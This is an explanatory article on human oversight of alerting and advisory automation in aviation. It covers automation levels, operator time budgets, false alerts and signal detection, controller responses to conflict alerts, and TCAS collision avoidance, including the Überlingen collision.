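# Human oversight and operating procedures when AI advises pilots, controllers and other operators in time-critical decisions

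## What it means for a machine to advise and a human to decide

An advisory system alerts a trained person to a danger, or recommends an action, and leaves that person to carry out the action or decline it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call this person the operator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, emergency dispatchers, doctors and nuclear reactor crews all work with such systems. In most of these settings, the operator has the authority to override the system, which means to reject, change or stop what it recommends or does.

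The authority to reject a machine's advice does not guarantee a good decision. A controller may be free to ignore any alert but unable to tell, in the time left, whether a particular alert is right. How useful the authority is depends on what kind of help the machine gives and how long the operator has to judge it.

### From showing information to taking control

The simplest systems only show information. A controller's situation display, for example, uses radar data to show each aircraft's position and height, and the controller has to spot any trouble unaided.

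In a warning system, a program checks the same data for danger. The standard example in air traffic control is short term conflict alert, which flashes or sounds when the program predicts a conflict, meaning that two aircraft will come closer together than the rules allow. EUROCONTROL (2017), which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, says in its guidelines that the alert exists because people notice and interpret information selectively, so a controller can overlook a conflict shown on the screen. The alert gives the controller up to two minutes' warning but does not suggest how to resolve the conflict.

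A recommending system also proposes a solution. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes tools that compute a conflict-free path and propose it to the controller. Similarly, a pilot's collision avoidance system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

The fourth kind acts unless someone stops it. In September 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground collision avoidance system. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system takes the controls, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can also disable it. This is not strictly advice, since the pilot need not agree to anything, but it belongs in the comparison because the F-16 already had systems that advised the pilot.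 Amy Burns, a programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the aircraft had carried six different warning systems against flying into the ground and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings could not help a pilot who had lost consciousness, and the systems often went off so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

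According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the automatic system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014. This is the developer's own count, and credit is sometimes hard to assign. The first pilot on the list, for example, was awake and pulled up harder than the computer would have. Still, the contrast with the six warnings, which had no measurable effect, is large.

A gentler example from civil aviation is Garmin's Autoland, which can land a small aircraft without a pilot's help. It was first used in service in December 2025, with two capable pilots aboard. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet out of Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. According to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*,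 after some confusion they chose to monitor the system rather than disengage it because the flying conditions were complex. The aircraft landed safely. The pilots had both the authority and the time to override the system, and judged it better to leave it engaged.

EUROCONTROL also distinguishes safety nets from decision support tools. Conflict alert is a safety net. Its only purpose is safety, and managers ignore it when they work out how many aircraft a sector (one block of controlled airspace) can take. A decision support tool may also help the controller handle more traffic, and may change how the controller works. If a safety net fails, the controller therefore still has a workload that managers set without counting on it, but if a decision support tool fails, the controller may be holding more aircraft than anyone would have assigned to an unaided person.

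### Four stages of automation

The usual vocabulary for these differences comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divide functions into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. They also argue that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it, so designers who choose what to automate are also choosing what work is left for people.

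The F-16 system automates all four stages. Satellite and inertial navigation locate the jet over a stored terrain map. The program continually computes the path of a pull-up and compares it with the highest points ahead. When that path would meet the ground, the program selects a recovery, and the flight control computer flies it. Conflict alert covers only the first two stages. A tool that proposes a new flight path also covers the third, and the controller and the pilot do the rest. Advice therefore means that a machine analyzes the situation and often selects an option, while a person makes the final decision and carries it out.

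For the third stage, the three researchers also set out a ten-level scale, which Gawron (2019) reproduces in *Automation in Aviation*. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist and at level 4 one suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts without consulting the human. At level 7 it always informs the human afterwards, at level 8 only if asked, and at level 9 only if the computer decides to. At level 10 the human has no part at all.

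The step from level 5 to level 6 is the biggest on this scale for oversight. Up to level 5, the machine takes no action if the operator does nothing, but from level 6 it goes ahead with an action that nobody has checked. Which is safer depends on the consequences of inaction. If a jet is diving at the ground, it is clearly safer for the machine to act. The answer is much less clear when two aircraft may or may not come too close, because a needless turn can create a new conflict.

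The model sorts equipment well, but it may predict behaviour poorly. In a reply to a fellow human factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often do not match observations in real settings.

### What human oversight consists of

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign the role and train someone for it; someone who happens to be nearby does not count. An operator who approves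 every recommendation and prevents no harm is not providing effective oversight, even if the records are complete.

The framework distinguishes three forms of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, so they must already know the situation well enough to do that safely. Error detection is harder because the system may appear to be working normally, and the operator has to notice that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it. For example, a proposed flight path might resolve one conflict but create another, or omit something that only the controller knows. In the third form, synergy, the operator rejects bad advice and accepts good advice, ideally so that person and machine together do better than either would alone.

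Some invented numbers show why synergy is so hard to reach. Suppose a system gives the right advice 95 times in 100. An operator catches and corrects four of the five errors, which sounds excellent, but also overrides six of the 95 correct recommendations and gets those wrong. The pair is now right 93 times, and the machine alone would have done better. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the operator corrects and *w* the share of its correct advice that the operator wrongly overrides, the operator improves on the machine only when

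*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

If the machine errs 5% of the time and the operator corrects four in five of those errors, *w* has to stay below about 4% for the operator to reduce the total number of errors. If the machine errs 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.8%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they seldom are, and preventing a rare fatal error can justify many needless overrides. Still, as the machine improves, an operator who once reduced the total number of errors can begin to increase it without getting any worse at the job.

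Gaube and colleagues describe oversight in air traffic control as something controllers exercise whenever they accept or override a suggestion, rather than as a separate check at the end. Controllers and their supervisors may also disable a malfunctioning tool. Gaube and colleagues expect heavy workload and an unclear division of responsibility between controller and supervisor to cause trouble. They also note that nobody can pause an aircraft in flight while people think.

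### The time budget

The time budget is the time between an alert and the last moment at which action still prevents harm. Five things use it up, and their sum has to fit inside it:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + waiting for a response ≤ time budget

The last item on the left is the time the aircraft, reactor or patient takes to respond. A heavy aircraft takes time to change direction and a drug takes time to work, however fast the operator acts. The other four items resemble the breakdown the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses to analyse how reactor operators might fail: detection, understanding, decision-making and execution, plus coordination between teams.

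Coordination can take as much time as thinking. EUROCONTROL describes the response to a conflict alert as two loosely coupled loops, one on the ground and one in the air, with fixed or variable delays. The controller has to notice the alert, work out what is happening, choose an instruction and say it over the radio. The flight crew then has to hear it, understand it and act on it before the aircraft begins to turn or climb. A two-minute warning has to cover all of this. *Performance and safety Aspects of Short-term Conflict Alert* (Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud, 2010) uses real incidents from France, Switzerland, Germany and several other countries to time parts of this chain separately, including the delay between the controller's first avoiding instruction and the start of the pilot's response.

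To judge whether a time budget is sufficient, designers need to estimate the probability that an operator will need more time than is available, not just compare averages. The NRC has paid a national laboratory to study ways of estimating this probability. Suppose that crews need 40 seconds on average and have 60. If their times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, about 2% of crews run out of time. If the standard deviation is 20 seconds, about 16% do. To reduce that 16% to 2%, designers would have to make the alert come 20 seconds earlier or find a way to speed up the slow responses. But operators may ignore earlier alerts, as happened with warnings in the F-16.

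The time available changes what a human can contribute. In test flights for the F-16 system, pilots did not want to come within about 1.5 seconds of hitting the ground. The designers therefore set the system to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, late enough to avoid interfering with the pilot and too late for the pilot to recover unaided. Nobody can weigh a recommendation in that time. People exercise their judgement beforehand, when engineers choose and test the threshold and when the pilot leaves the system on.

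With a minute or two, a controller can look at the display, form a view, give an instruction and perhaps correct it once, but has no time to investigate why the alert went off. A little more time allows different remedies. Gaube and colleagues mention AI predictions of traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, and a supervisor with that much notice can split a busy sector in two before it overloads.

When a decision can take hours, as with a non-urgent scan that an AI tool has marked as suspicious, the radiologist in principle usually has time to go back to the images or ask a colleague. But Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly, and a radiologist with a long queue may in practice not have much more time than the controller.

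### What machine learning changes

Older advisory systems follow rules that engineers wrote. A basic conflict alert projects each aircraft's track a short time ahead and goes off if the predicted distance between two aircraft falls below a threshold. An engineer can usually trace a false alert to the threshold or to bad input data. In machine learning, developers adjust a program until its outputs fit a large number of examples, so its behaviour comes from the data rather than from written rules.

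EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, lists the resulting difficulties in a concept paper on machine learning systems that assist humans or work in a team with them. The training data may contain mistakes or fail to represent the conditions the system will meet. The model may be too simple to capture the real pattern, or so flexible that it also learns chance patterns in its training examples. Either flaw can make it behave in ways its developers did not intend, in cases that are hard to predict. The model's complexity also limits how well people can understand its behaviour, so the reasons for a given recommendation are hard to show. EASA observes that aviation's safety standards have pushed some applicants back towards AI built on explicit knowledge. Gaube and colleagues add that a model's performance can drift over time, so what an operator learned about a tool last year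 may no longer hold.

The two approaches differ in degree. Gawron quotes a 1997 warning by Charles Billings, a specialist in aircraft automation, that the more complex software becomes, the harder it is to verify that it will always work as intended. One system can also combine both approaches. In one of EASA's test cases, machine learning improves predictions of how fast an aircraft will climb or descend, and these predictions feed into a larger trajectory calculation. A controller who uses the result may not know which part of it came from machine learning.

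Evidence from older automation is still relevant, mainly because so much of it is about people. F-16 pilots switched off warnings that came too early, and they would presumably have found equally early warnings from a neural network just as annoying. People are poor at monitoring passively for long periods, whatever they monitor. There is also no obvious reason for automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong machine advice or to miss what the machine did not report, to vanish when the advice comes from a learned model. The time needed for each step of a decision also adds up in the same way.

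Older findings are less safe to apply to learned systems when they depend on the operator knowing how the machine fails. Conflict alert has been in wide use for decades, so controllers have had time to learn which situations trigger needless alerts and to dismiss those alerts quickly. A learned system may fail in situations that look ordinary to a person, and retraining may change where it fails. If so, older studies probably overstate how well operators will catch its errors. They could also understate it, because a learned system that raises fewer needless alerts would leave operators more attention for the ones that matter. Older evidence is least useful for systems in which several AI models interact. Gaube and colleagues think real-time human oversight of these systems may be infeasible, and suggest that they may also need limits that people set before deployment.

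## When a system should speak up, and why many alerts are false

An alerting system has to use uncertain evidence to determine whether to give an alert. Short-term conflict alert, for instance, uses radar positions that contain small errors and a projection of each aircraft's path. Its designers set an alert threshold, which is how strong the evidence of a conflict must be before the alert goes off. With a low threshold, the system catches almost every danger but also gives many false alerts. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alerts but causes the system to miss some dangers.

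### Hits, misses and the threshold

Signal detection theory sorts an alerting system's outcomes into four kinds. When a danger exists, the system either alerts (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). When no danger exists, it either alerts (a false alert) or stays silent (a correct rejection).

How often each of these occurs depends on the system's sensitivity and its bias. Sensitivity is how well it can tell dangerous situations from safe ones. Bias is how readily it alerts, which designers set by moving the threshold. On a graph of the strength of evidence, safe situations form one bell curve, dangerous situations form another further to the right, and the threshold is a vertical line. Sensitivity is measured as the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, written *d′*. When the curves overlap, every threshold produces some errors. Moving the threshold left turns some misses into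 hits but also turns some correct rejections into false alerts. To reduce both kinds of error at once, engineers have to increase sensitivity, for example with more accurate radar or better predictions of flight paths.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a field study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that air traffic alerts have a low threshold because a missed conflict can end in a collision, while a needless alert does far less harm. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alert, the system should alert whenever the chance of real danger is above about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of the alerts just above that threshold will be false, even though the threshold is well chosen. But this reasoning assumes that each false alert does the same small amount of harm. If false alerts also make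 operators slower to respond to real ones, they do more harm than that, and the threshold should be higher.

### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alerts

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the situations a system checks is dangerous. The system catches 99% of the dangers and wrongly alerts in only 1% of the safe cases. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are safe, so the operator gets 99 true alerts and 999 false ones. Only about 9% of the alerts are real, even though the system is right 99% of the time. In general,

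share of alerts that are real = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the base rate (the share of situations that are dangerous), *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the share of safe situations in which the system alerts. Statisticians call the result the positive predictive value. With the same system, it is about 92% if 1 situation in 10 is dangerous, 50% if 1 in 100 is, and 1% if 1 in 10,000 is.

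The threshold matters just as much. In the table below, only the threshold changes. The system's sensitivity and the base rate of 1 in 1,000 stay fixed, and both bell curves are assumed to have the same width.

| Threshold | Dangers caught, out of 100 | False alerts, out of 99,900 safe situations | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 37 | 71% |
| Middle | 99 | 999 | 9% |
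| Low | 99.9 | about 5,900 | 1.7% |

Catching nine more dangers costs about 960 extra false alerts. Catching most of the last one costs about 4,900 more.

The FAA's Conflict Probe, which looks for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, much further than conflict alert, shows the same pattern. To test it, engineers took recorded traffic around Washington and shifted the timing of flights to create conflicts. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) calculated from the results that the probe, with its existing settings, caught about 92% of conflicts in good time and wrongly alerted in about 8% of the other encounters. Only about 1 alert in 10 was real. The best of the changes the engineers tried raised this to about 1 in 5 and hardly affected the share of conflicts caught in good time. The share of alerts that are real would probably be lower in live traffic, where conflicts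 are rarer than in the test because controllers resolve most of them before they develop.

### The price of an earlier warning

An earlier warning gives the operator more time to respond, but the program has less information to base it on. The designers of conflict alert choose a look-ahead time, which is how far ahead the program projects each aircraft's path. Small errors in the projection grow with time. An aircraft at 480 knots covers 16 nautical miles in two minutes, so if it turns 5 degrees from its expected heading, it will be about 1.4 miles from its predicted position. After 20 minutes, the same turn puts it about 14 miles away, while the minimum separation at cruising height is typically 5 miles. This is why the Conflict Probe also uses flight plans.

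Allendoerfer and colleagues name two timing errors. A "false alert but early" is one the program would not have given if it had waited. For example, two aircraft may be heading for the same point, but one is due to turn 20 degrees left in 12 seconds. A "hit but late" is a correct alert that leaves the controller too little time to prevent the loss of separation. Some late hits are unavoidable, such as when one of two aircraft landing on closely spaced parallel runways suddenly turns towards the other, which no reasonable program could have predicted. Otherwise, a longer look-ahead time reduces late hits but increases early false alerts.

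The look-ahead time therefore has to be based on measured response times for both people and aircraft. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended in 2007 that the FAA study controller and pilot response times to get better figures. Without those measurements, an engineer may add a generous margin, which causes more false alerts.

### Compliance and reliance

In 2004, the human factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways an operator can trust an alerting system. Compliance is acting when the system alerts, and reliance is not taking precautions when it is silent. He argued that a rational operator's compliance should depend only on the share of alerts that are real, and reliance only on the share of silences that are safe. In the example of 1 danger in 1,000, the operator would have good reason to doubt the alerts, since about 91% are false, but no reason to worry when the system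 is silent, since it misses a danger only once in almost 99,000 silences.

Some early evidence fitted this well. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of people flying simulated drones. When the aid tended to miss failures, participants looked less at the ground they were supposed to be searching. When it tended to give false alerts, they were slower to look at the instruments after an alert.

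But an earlier drone simulation by Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens had suggested that false alerts also weaken reliance, and Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this more directly in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. In their experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which went out of range in half of the trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials, one making only false alerts and the other only misses.

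After a true alert, students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. They knew this aid never gave false alerts, so they did not check. Students with the false-alert aid took 1.69 seconds, longer than those with no aid (0.91). They also steered worse than the perfect-aid group while the alarm was silent, so they were apparently still watching the gauge when they did not need to. False alerts reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

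However, the false-alert aid went off in 72 of the 80 test trials, and Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the constant interruptions may explain some of the harm. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, removed this problem by giving a red or green cue in every trial. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images and learned after each answer whether they were right. When green cues were right 90% of the time but red ones only 75%, the students made no measurable use of the green cues. They did use the green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time, but the accuracy of the green cues had no effect on compliance with the red ones.

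This is irrational by Meyer's standard. In all four versions of the experiment, the students would have done better by simply following the cue, so this is another case in which people who could override a system made the result worse.

The experiments do not show that designers should always prefer misses to false alerts. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that a threshold producing four false alerts for every miss improved accuracy, and they considered miss-prone systems more harmful. In a dissertation on conflict detection, however, Colcombe found that more false alerts worsened performance on a second task. Wiczorek and colleagues deducted the same number of points for a missed target as for a false alarm, whereas a controller who misses a conflict may cause a collision. The laboratory experiments provide good evidence of how false alerts change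 attention, but designers cannot use them to set the alert threshold for a control room.

### The 70% rule

Wickens and Dixon also studied how accurate an aid must be to help. In 2007 they pooled 35 comparisons from 16 experiments in which people worked with and without an imperfect aid. They estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is more likely to harm performance than improve it. The 95% confidence interval for this threshold, the range of values compatible with the data, was 63% to 77%.

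The evidence for this rule, which researchers often quote, is weaker than it looks. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 studies and a better measure of how much each aid helped or hurt, and got a similar estimate of 65%, but with an interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from the aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Most participants were students, and only one study used working air traffic controllers. Rein and colleagues suspect that even an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time could worsen experts' performance, because experts already perform well without help.

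It is also unclear what the percentage in the 70% rule refers to. The original analysis counted all correct responses, including correct rejections, where the system rightly stays silent. By that measure, the Conflict Probe with its existing settings was about 92% reliable. Without correct rejections, it was about 10% reliable. Neither figure is ideal, because the first includes silence about aircraft more than 20 miles apart, which would not worry any controller, while the second ignores correct silence altogether. Allendoerfer and colleagues concluded that conflict alerts fell far short of the 70% rule, but they compared it with the share of alerts that were useful, which is a different measure. Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between the share of alerts that were real and the benefit people got from an aid.

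A single reliability percentage also doesn't show whether an aid tends to miss failures or give false alerts. Both imperfect aids in the students' gauge experiment were 60% reliable. Students with the miss-prone aid detected failures about as well as those without an aid, while students with the false-alert aid did clearly worse.

### What controllers do when conflict alert goes off

The FAA commissioned its field study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, in which controllers seemed to have missed the alerts or failed to respond properly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had found the same problem in 11 accident investigations since 2002. Allendoerfer and colleagues matched 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what the controllers said on the radio.

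Controllers did not respond to 62% of alerts at en-route centres, which handle cruising aircraft, or to 44% at terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports. When they did respond, they had acted before the alert in 67% of cases. Allendoerfer and colleagues count an alert as nuisance or unnecessary if the controller either did not respond or had already acted, which gives 87% for en-route centres and 81% for terminal facilities. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), a conference paper from the following year, gives nuisance rates of 62% and 44%.

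Many of these alerts were correct by the system's rules. Some concerned military aircraft flying close together by arrangement, or aircraft whose pilots had agreed to keep clear of each other by sight. Others went off while the controller was already fixing the problem. When an alert did come before the controller's first response, the median delay before the controller told an aircraft to change course, height or speed was about 88 seconds. Controllers seem to have watched the situation and stepped in only when it did not resolve itself.

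The estimate of 81–87% probably overstates the share of worthless alerts, because a recording cannot show whether a silent controller checked the display in response to an alert and decided that all was well. Still, controllers in these facilities clearly had to deal with many alerts for each one that prompted any action.

False alerts do not always lead controllers to neglect real ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this cry-wolf effect in radar data on 497 conflict alerts from five facilities, and 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with higher false-alert rates did not have more ignored or delayed responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation. As in the FAA study, controllers often acted before the alert.

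The controllers were watching the traffic anyway, so their response did not depend much on whether they trusted the alert. That may be why they did not show the effect that students showed in the laboratory. However, the comparison covers only five facilities and may use some of the recordings from the FAA's own study. It also provides little evidence about the rare case in which a controller is overloaded and has not seen the conflict. The FAA study found no loss of separation among 1,573 alerts, but that result is compatible with a loss of separation in roughly one of every 500 alerts.

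The collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025 was such a rare case. An Army helicopter hit an airliner on its final approach, and 67 people died. According to the NTSB (2026), one controller was handling both the local and the helicopter positions. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a conflict alert went off, one of nearly half a dozen that evening. The controller did not ignore the conflict and told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but did not give the formal safety alert. It is hard to know whether fewer alerts earlier in the evening would have changed the response. When presenting its findings, the NTSB called desensitisation a concern because alerts were common at the airport, and noted that the alert looks and sounds the same however severe the conflict is.

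Some systems' alerts are so rarely real that operators could reasonably get into the habit of ignoring them. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of conflict alerts in West African upper airspace, where experts judged 313 of 315 to be false. Controllers there also had other conflict warnings that were accurate. According to the paper, if a frequent false alert sounds the same as other alarms, controllers may start to ignore those alarms too.

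Overall, the field evidence suggests that frequent false alerts do not always lead operators to neglect them. Experienced operators who can see the underlying situation for themselves seem able to tolerate a great many. The risk of neglect is greater for operators who rely on the alert to learn of the danger because they are too busy to check for it themselves or cannot easily do so.

### Reducing false alerts, or the harm they do

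Graded alerts become more noticeable as the danger gets closer. Allendoerfer and colleagues sketch three levels for conflict alert, from slowly flashing letters beside the aircraft to a fast-flashing red label with a high-pitched tone. This lets the system keep its long look-ahead time without sounding a loud alarm for every alert. But a busy controller may overlook the quiet first level, or learn to wait for the loud one and lose most of the time budget. Designers also face the original threshold problem at each of the three levels, because they have to decide where each one begins.

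A likelihood display shows how probable the danger is. To build one, engineers have to compare many past alerts with what happened next. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite experiments in which graded and likelihood alerts reduced the harm from false alerts, especially under heavy workload, but Colcombe found that likelihood alerts did not make up for the drawbacks of a lower threshold. People may also make poor use of the extra information. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had a fairly accurate aid that gave a yes or no and an estimate of its certainty. They combined its advice with their own judgement much less efficiently than pairs of people combined their judgements.

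Filtering by context addresses the cause of false alerts. If the program has a record that a controller has already told an aircraft to turn, it can leave out an alert that assumes the aircraft will fly straight on. This is one of the few remedies that improve sensitivity rather than just moving the threshold. But many instructions are given only by radio, so controllers would have to type each one in, which takes time when they are busiest. The filter may also hold back a needed alert for too long if the pilot misses the instruction to turn.

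Better maintenance would be enough to prevent some false alerts. At one facility, a controller told a pilot that a low-altitude warning kept going off on a normal approach because someone had programmed the wrong heights for the area. Controllers still had to pass the warning on.

The last option is to suppress alerts, either one at a time or for a whole area. People without a good official method improvise, and accident investigators once found a low-altitude warning speaker muffled with paper and masking tape. But any suppressed alert might have warned of a real danger. In 2000 the NTSB recommended that the FAA shrink the areas where it suppressed low-altitude warnings, while Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted better suppression tools and more use of them. They noted that controllers fear blame if they silence an alert and an accident follows.

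Their compromise is a snooze function. A suppressed alert would return if the aircraft were still in conflict 20 seconds later, or if the predicted loss of separation came closer. For aircraft landing on parallel runways, they suggest the system could stay silent when the predicted loss is 75 seconds away but always alert at 25 seconds. This would remove many needless alerts but leave little time to respond. A controller and pilot need about 11 seconds on average to exchange an instruction, and a landing aircraft needs another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and begin to climb. The controller would have two to four seconds to notice the alert, understand it and decide what to do.

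## Collision avoidance advice in the cockpit

TCAS II, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, advises airline pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft is about to come dangerously close. International rules have required airliners to carry this kind of equipment since the early 2000s, and at least 25,000 aircraft now have it. Pilots usually have 15 to 35 seconds to act on the advice. Radar recordings show how often they follow it, which makes TCAS II a good case for studying the value of human authority when time is very short.

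### From a radio reply to an instruction

According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), collision avoidance equipment sends a radio signal about once a second to the transponders of nearby aircraft. A transponder replies automatically, and on most aircraft the reply includes the aircraft's height. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the change in distance between replies gives the closing speed. The system needs no equipment on the ground, so it still works when air traffic control has failed. But it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. Over Brazil in 2006, a business jet's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing. The jet hit a Boeing 737, and all 154 people on the Boeing died.

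The program next estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest. In the simplest version, this is the distance between them divided by their closing speed. Two jets 8.75 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 35 seconds. Because the program uses time rather than distance, pilots get as much warning of a fast aircraft as of a slow one.

Simple division fails when one aircraft slowly drifts towards another. At a closing speed of 60 knots, the estimate would not fall to 35 seconds until they were 0.6 miles apart, when a small turn could bring them together almost at once. The program therefore uses a modified time:

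*τ* = (*r* − *D*²/*r*) / *c*

Here *r* is the distance, *c* is the closing speed and *D* is a safety distance, 1.1 nautical miles at cruising height. With this correction, the slow pair reaches the 35-second threshold at about 1.4 miles. The program also checks whether the aircraft are close in height or soon will be, and treats the other aircraft as a threat only if it meets both the time and height conditions.

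Before that point, the crew usually gets a traffic advisory, in which a voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft turns amber on a display. Pilots should look for the aircraft and get ready, but must not manoeuvre yet. The display can be wrong about the other aircraft's direction by up to 30 degrees, and a turn based on it could create a conflict.

If the danger remains, the program selects a resolution advisory. It first calculates where the aircraft would end up if it climbed and if it descended, and normally picks the direction that gives more vertical distance. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre that achieves the target distance. In a year of European radar data, 64% of first resolution advisories were "Level off", an instruction to stop climbing or descending.

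When both aircraft have the system, the two systems must give compatible advice. The first to identify a threat selects a direction and sends the other a restriction, such as "do not pass above". The second then selects the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its advice. EUROCONTROL notes that "coordination" is a slightly misleading term for this, since each aircraft only transmits its own intended direction. The transmission goes out before either pilot has responded, so it gives the advised direction, which the pilot may not follow.

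### The time budget for a resolution advisory

The program assumes that the pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds and changes the vertical speed with an acceleration of a quarter of *g*, the acceleration of gravity. For a standard climb or descent the target is 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Starting from level flight, the height gained or lost by the moment of closest approach is

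*v* × (*T* − *d* − *v*/2*a*)

where *v* is the target vertical speed, *T* the warning time, *d* the pilot's delay and *a* the acceleration. In the table, the last column comes from this formula. The other figures are the system's own thresholds.

| Height of aircraft | Traffic advisory (seconds before closest approach) | Resolution advisory (seconds before closest approach) | Vertical distance aimed for (feet) | Height change from a standard response (feet) |
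|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 feet above ground | 20 | none | none | none |
| 1,000–2,350 feet above ground | 25 | 15 | 300 | about 210 |
| 2,350 feet above ground to 5,000 feet | 30 | 20 | 300 | about 340 |
| 5,000–10,000 feet | 40 | 25 | 350 | about 460 |
| 10,000–20,000 feet | 45 | 30 | 400 | about 590 |
| 20,000–42,000 feet | 48 | 35 | 600 | about 710 |

Each second of delay reduces the vertical separation a pilot can achieve by 25 feet. In cruise, a pilot who starts at the same height as the other aircraft can respond about 4 seconds late and still achieve 600 feet of separation without the other aircraft manoeuvring. Just above 1,000 feet, even a perfect response achieves less than 300 feet unless the aircraft already have some vertical separation or the other one also manoeuvres. These figures assume nominal warning times. If an aircraft turns or climbs suddenly, the resolution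 advisory may come much later, sometimes with no traffic advisory before it.

The system fits within this time limit by leaving the pilot little to work out. It detects the danger and chooses the response, and the traffic advisory gives the crew 10 to 15 seconds to prepare. If the first manoeuvre is not working, the system can issue a new instruction to climb or descend faster, at 2,500 feet per minute, or to reverse direction. Pilots then have only 2.5 seconds to begin responding.

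### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 converged near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS II, which advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller did not know about this advice and told the Tupolev to descend. Its pilot obeyed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed their resolution advisory, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

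Each crew was following an instruction from a source it had good reason to trust. The Tupolev's pilot may well have thought the controller was better informed, since a controller can see all the traffic. EUROCONTROL warns pilots against this assumption, because a controller usually learns of a resolution advisory only when a pilot reports it. Doing the opposite of a resolution advisory is also worse than ignoring it, because the other aircraft is moving in the direction that would be safe if both pilots complied.

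The same thing had nearly happened near Yaizu, Japan, 17 months earlier. A controller told the crew of a Boeing 747 to descend just as their collision avoidance system advised a climb, while the crew of a DC-10 correctly followed their own system's advice to descend. The two crews saw each other's aircraft and manoeuvred violently at the last moment to avoid a collision, injuring 100 of the 677 people on board the two aircraft.

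A weakness in the software made this kind of mistake harder to recover from. The version on the aircraft at Überlingen could reverse its advice when a manoeuvre was not working, but failed to do so if both aircraft were climbing or descending together within 100 feet of each other. EUROCONTROL counted eight more such cases in European airspace in the five years after the collision. A new version, 7.1, monitors whether the aircraft is moving in the advised direction. If one pilot goes the wrong way, it can reverse the advice to the pilot who complied, provided at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advice and at least 4 remain. Europe did not require version 7.1 on all larger aircraft until December 2015, more than 13 years after Überlingen.

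### Which instruction comes first

Some of the relevant rules already existed. A letter from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, apparently from 2002 judging by its reference number, quotes guidance that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to a resolution advisory. It also quotes a rule that controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once the pilot has reported an advisory. Neither the guidance nor the rule directly addresses what a pilot should do when a controller who does not know about the advisory gives a conflicting instruction, as happened to the Tupolev's pilot.

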